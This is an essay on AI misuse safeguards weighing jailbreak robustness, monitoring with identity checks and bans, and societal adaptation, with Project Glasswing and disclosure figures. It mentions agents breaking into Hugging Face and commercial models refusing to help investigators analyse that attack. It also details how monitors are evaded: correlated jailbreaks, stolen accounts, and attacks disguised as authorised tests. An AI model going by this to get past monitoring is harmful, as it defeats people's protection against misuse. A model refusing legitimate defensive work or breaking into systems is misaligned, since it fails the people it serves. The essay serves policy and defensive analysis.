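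Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was about as risky as existing models is a comparison of this kind. If each company accepted slightly more risk than the last one had, the total risk could grow a lot without anyone making an obviously reckless decision. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened. As a precaution, Anthropic requires approval from its board and an oversight trust when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on such a comparison.

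### The case for releasing with safeguards

Supporters of releasing models with safeguards argue that withholding a model gains little time because competitors will soon release something similar. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI released Astra less than three months after Fable 5. If Astra was at least as useful to attackers and no harder to jailbreak, holding Fable 5 back for a year would have gained less than three months.

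Astra supports only half of that argument, though. A competitor did catch up quickly, but it also delayed its model to add safeguards and restricted the most dangerous features. And a release in September can't undo any misuse that an earlier release allowed over the summer.

Another reply is that defenders need the models. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and Project Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by June. A general release reaches many more, but Fable 5 is meant to block some of what defenders most want, including penetration testing and exploit development. It does let them repair known flaws, and Anthropic says checking, disclosing and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck in cybersecurity. So a guarded release helps defenders with an important task, and their need for the full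 model is mainly a reason to expand vetted access.

Deployment can also reveal attacks that earlier testing misses. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Amazon's researchers found a new way past them within about two days of its release. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the technique. The company learned from the release, even if it was right that the technique did little harm.

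But Amazon was already working with Anthropic and might have found the same weakness in a private test. OpenAI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 with automated attacks, which don't require a public release. To show that general release teaches developers something they couldn't learn more safely, a company would have to publish which serious jailbreaks it found only through public use, and what its robustness researchers did with them.

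## Whether robustness is the best use of the time

If safeguards gain a few months, people other than robustness researchers could use that time too. AI companies could get better at catching misusers, which may not require robust models, and everyone else could repair vulnerable software and prepare for disease outbreaks. Spending the time on robustness makes sense only if it prevents more harm than the same effort would elsewhere.

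### The 2023 debate

Aidan O'Gara argued for robustness research in a 2023 online post. He wrote that AI models might soon be able to help someone cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and that jailbreaks could already get harmful answers out of the leading models. A model that consistently refused would prevent this kind of misuse. O'Gara didn't expect an easy solution, but he thought language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers, partly because a company can watch its users and ban those who attack the model. Even a defence that stopped only some attacks would help, since most people can't invent new attacks.

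The argument assumes that closed models will be more dangerous than open-weight ones, and that misusers will be able to send requests to the closed ones. O'Gara expected both to be true for the next few years. Three years later, the best closed models are still the most dangerous at hacking, but they lead open-weight models by only months. Making closed models robust would protect against misuse of each new capability until an open-weight model caught up.

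Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in the comments that companies could prevent catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the best available. He agreed that greater robustness would help considerably, but thought that monitoring, identity checks and bans would be much easier to get right. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* expands on his reply.

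O'Gara answered that the monitors would be AI systems too, so attackers could fool them, and people would have to do whatever the monitors couldn't. He estimated the cost of having people read everything on a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. If a user sends 300 queries a month and each takes 15 seconds to read, that is 75 minutes of work, which costs $6.25 at $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. Robust monitors could save most of that money. So part of the value of robustness research is making monitoring cheaper, even if the main model never becomes robust.

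### Catching attackers who need many answers

In Redwood's plan for biology, an AI company removes the subject from its main model's training data and offers a separate biology model to people who need one. These users have to prove who they are, for instance with a passport, and might pay five times the usual price. Several AI monitors read the traffic, each built differently so that the same trick is less likely to fool them all. Biologists check the most suspicious queries, and the company bans anyone they catch and reports that person to the FBI. The plan doesn't depend on a robust model arriving later, so the safeguards are a lasting arrangement.

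The plan relies on attackers needing a lot of help. Redwood assumes that someone who isn't an expert would need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon, while the company has to catch them only once. If each query has a probability p of exposing the attacker, and the queries are independent, the chance of escaping detection n times is

(1 − p)^n

In Redwood's example, monitors detect 5% of harmful queries and an attacker needs 100 answers. The chance of escaping detection every time is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches about 99.4% of such attackers before they finish.

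The example assumes that people can review the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. If the biology model received a million queries a day, people would have to review 1,000 of them. At five minutes each, that would require about ten full-time reviewers, which a large AI company could easily afford.

Catching someone before the hundredth answer may be too late if they have already learned what they needed from the first 90. Most attackers wouldn't get that far, since half would be caught within 14 queries. But if 30 very good answers were enough, 21% would get them before being caught. Redwood doubts that so few answers would help much, but acknowledges that its plan may depend on this.

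The number of attackers also matters. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of escaping, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one did. Redwood suggests a rule that would require the company to shut the biology service down or make detection much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into people trying to build biological weapons with the company's models.

### Where the calculation fails

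The biggest weakness of the calculation is its assumption that queries are independent. A 5% detection rate could mean that every attacker has a 5% chance of exposure on each query. It could also mean that the monitors always catch one attacker in 20 and never catch the other 19, who have a jailbreak that gets past every monitor. In the second case, 95% of attackers escape however many queries they make.

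A universal jailbreak that also fooled the monitors would create this problem. Redwood hopes the company would ban attackers before their experiments produced one that beats all the monitors. That is more plausible if the monitors work silently. Claude Fable 5's classifiers act during the conversation, which stops harmful answers sooner but can also show attackers which attempts fail. Redwood recognises this trade-off. It also expects attackers could practise on a copy of the system built from open-weight models, so it would have red teams do the same. The safeguards would pass if a team making about 50 varied harmful queries had a very high probability of getting caught.

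Bans also have to keep attackers from returning on other accounts. In Redwood's example, an attacker who made 100 queries would trigger detection about five times on average, so someone with stolen accounts could make all 100 queries using about six of them. Identity checks on new customers don't stop an attacker who takes over the account of someone who has already passed them.

Redwood expected AI to affect hacking mainly by making attackers' labour cheaper. It suggested that a company trying to keep the damage below $100 million might tolerate 100,000 harmful queries, or $1,000 of damage per query. That estimate is out of date, because a single query can now start an agent that works on an attack for hours. Monitors can examine each of the agent's steps, but they may misjudge every step in the same way if the attacker has disguised the whole task as an authorised security test.

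Anthropic now uses identity checks to decide who can use its models for advanced security work. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the company announced three levels of access in October 2026. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and the second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and flight control, and the US government helps vet applicants. These checks give Anthropic information that no classifier can get from a request alone.

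Redwood says its plan does nothing about misuse of open-weight models. It suggests withholding dangerous ones until there are strong defences against biological weapons, or until other steps in making such weapons are difficult enough. Companies can therefore rely on monitoring long term for the models they host, but the public still needs protection from models that others run.

### Defences outside the model

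Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a model has no information about how people will use its answers. Their clearest example is phishing. An email asking someone to open an attachment is harmless if the attachment is harmless, but the model writing the email has no access to the attachment. To prevent all phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work better because they check the attachment or website that does the damage.

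The same problem affects hacking, where an authorised test and a crime can involve identical requests. Making a model impossible to jailbreak wouldn't help if attackers could get what they wanted with requests that looked legitimate. This is a serious objection to relying on robustness, and better research wouldn't remove it.

This argument applies less well to requests that are harmful in almost any context. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, and *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures do belong in the model. Their biology example has also weakened. They wrote that information about making pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a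 language model's help, and that heavier users of the model were more likely to succeed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give some support to Redwood's approach. They think it is far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into a model, since an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from one account and perhaps at the attack itself. They want red teams to warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do.

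Toner wants to use the adaptation buffer for this kind of preparation. Besides screening DNA orders and investing in vaccines, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and planning how to recover from major cyberattacks. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field. AISI's version of the buffer is similar.

In both versions, the buffer can start before a dangerous model exists, as soon as defenders can see the capability coming. In spring 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Defenders who acted on such a forecast could have much longer than the few months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent.

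She doesn't promise that this will be enough. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive at once. Adaptation can also burden people who had no part in creating the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* recommends it as a complement to controls on AI systems, which is easier to defend than replacing one with the other. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that safeguards slow misuse only temporarily, so defenders should develop offensive AI in controlled settings.

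### What defenders did with early access

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what defenders do with extra time. Its purpose was to let defenders find flaws before attackers had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Within about a month, its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

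Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated serious. Security researchers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

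Later counts cover different things:

| What the count covers | Flaws found | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers, by late May | 530 | 75 |
| Partners' flaws from April to July, plus Anthropic's to October | about 134,500 | over 9,300 |
| Anthropic's public list of open-source findings, November 2 | 37,966 | 217 |

The figures for partners come from a survey. CNA reports that more than 33,000 of the flaws were serious, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives the number of fixes and says that only 33 organisations supplied data. Defenders had repaired about 7% of the flaws they found if the fixes covered flaws of every kind, or about 28% of the serious ones if all the fixes were for serious flaws.

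The public list looks much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to it between early September and early November, but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine.

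VulnCheck calls the result "a staggering failure", but the list probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed, and the list leaves out fixes that partners made to their own software. Even so, a large majority of the open-source findings seem to have remained unfixed seven months after the project began. By then, given the usual lag, attackers would have had an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview.

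Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has a reason to withhold some of them, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but withholding them also makes it hard to tell how much safer the project has made anyone.

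Defenders are mainly short of people. Anthropic said in May that the limit on fixing flaws was how many people could check and report them and design and deploy repairs. Companies repairing their own code have moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access to a stronger model helped defenders find more flaws but added few people to fix them.

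### What defenders can finish in a few months

Defenders can repair a typical software flaw well within a buffer of four to seven months. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Users then have to install the repair. Aspen Digital, a policy programme that favours giving defenders more help rather than restricting models, reports that organisations take a median of 43 days to fully resolve flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 32. Together, the two steps would take roughly two months.

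Maintainers can't patch thousands of flaws at once, and the last users to install a patch may be the ones who matter most. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, less than a day after its disclosure, so publishing a patch can increase the danger for anyone who hasn't installed it.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced hacking abilities would soon be widely available. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. They said AI would be especially good at exploiting weaknesses such as slow patching, old systems, unnecessary internet connections and weak access controls. Most of their advice was to take basic measures that organisations could have taken years ago.

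Anthropic is already planning for a shorter buffer. From January 2027, it will give software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic is making the change because other people with AI models increasingly find the same flaws. It will allow more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocols, where repairs take longer. Some serious flaws it reported under the old rules had already gone unpublished for more than 90 days.

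Screening DNA orders takes longer to arrange. Suppliers can check orders before shipping them, but an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't. Getting them all to screen requires laws or conditions on funding. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 led to screening rules for federally funded buyers, but these weren't due to apply until spring 2025, about 18 months after the order. If a government waited for a dangerous model to appear before writing such rules, the time gained from deployment safeguards would probably run out before the rules took effect.

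Vaccines take even longer if work starts from nothing. Britain approved its first Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, despite enormous funding and years of earlier research. Nobody can design a vaccine for an unknown pathogen in advance, so preparation means building factories and developing treatments that work against many diseases. A few months would make little difference to that work.

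Late preparation is still useful, though. A vaccine factory that opens a year after novices gain access to a dangerous model can save lives in every later outbreak, whatever its cause. A robust version of that model, released equally late, would do little good if people could already download an equivalent. This is the strongest reason to put adaptation first. Much adaptation also works against open-weight models and stored jailbreaks, and defenders benefit from each part as they finish it.

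Robustness research is a better use of the time when adaptation can do little against a threat, such as a new pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. Keeping the most capable models from helping to create such a pathogen would be very valuable, even for a few months.

### Where the uses compete

Security specialists are probably the scarcest resource that all three uses need. Someone who can tell whether a software flaw is real may also be good at attacking a classifier or finding weaknesses in a model. When Anthropic moves such people to safeguards, it may have fewer to check Glasswing's findings. It could pay outside firms to check more of the findings, but those firms hire from the same small group.

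AI safety funders face a similar choice, because money they grant for robustness can't go to monitoring. Although they took opposite sides in the 2023 debate, neither O'Gara nor Greenblatt wanted the whole field to work on robustness. O'Gara thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work. Greenblatt thought most people would do more good by trying to prevent AI systems from taking control than by working on the misuse of hosted models.

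Safeguards can also hinder adaptation without taking money from it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the company's investigators asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused. According to Aspen Digital, the investigators turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Verifying defenders' identities before an emergency would reduce this conflict, but it wouldn't help an organisation that hadn't applied for verification.

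A method that makes a model harder to fool may also make the monitors harder to fool, so robustness and monitoring compete less than they seem to. Biological preparation hardly competes with either, because vaccine researchers, DNA suppliers and public health agencies have different skills from people who study jailbreaks, and most of their money comes from other budgets. Governments can pay for that work now without taking anyone away from robustness research.
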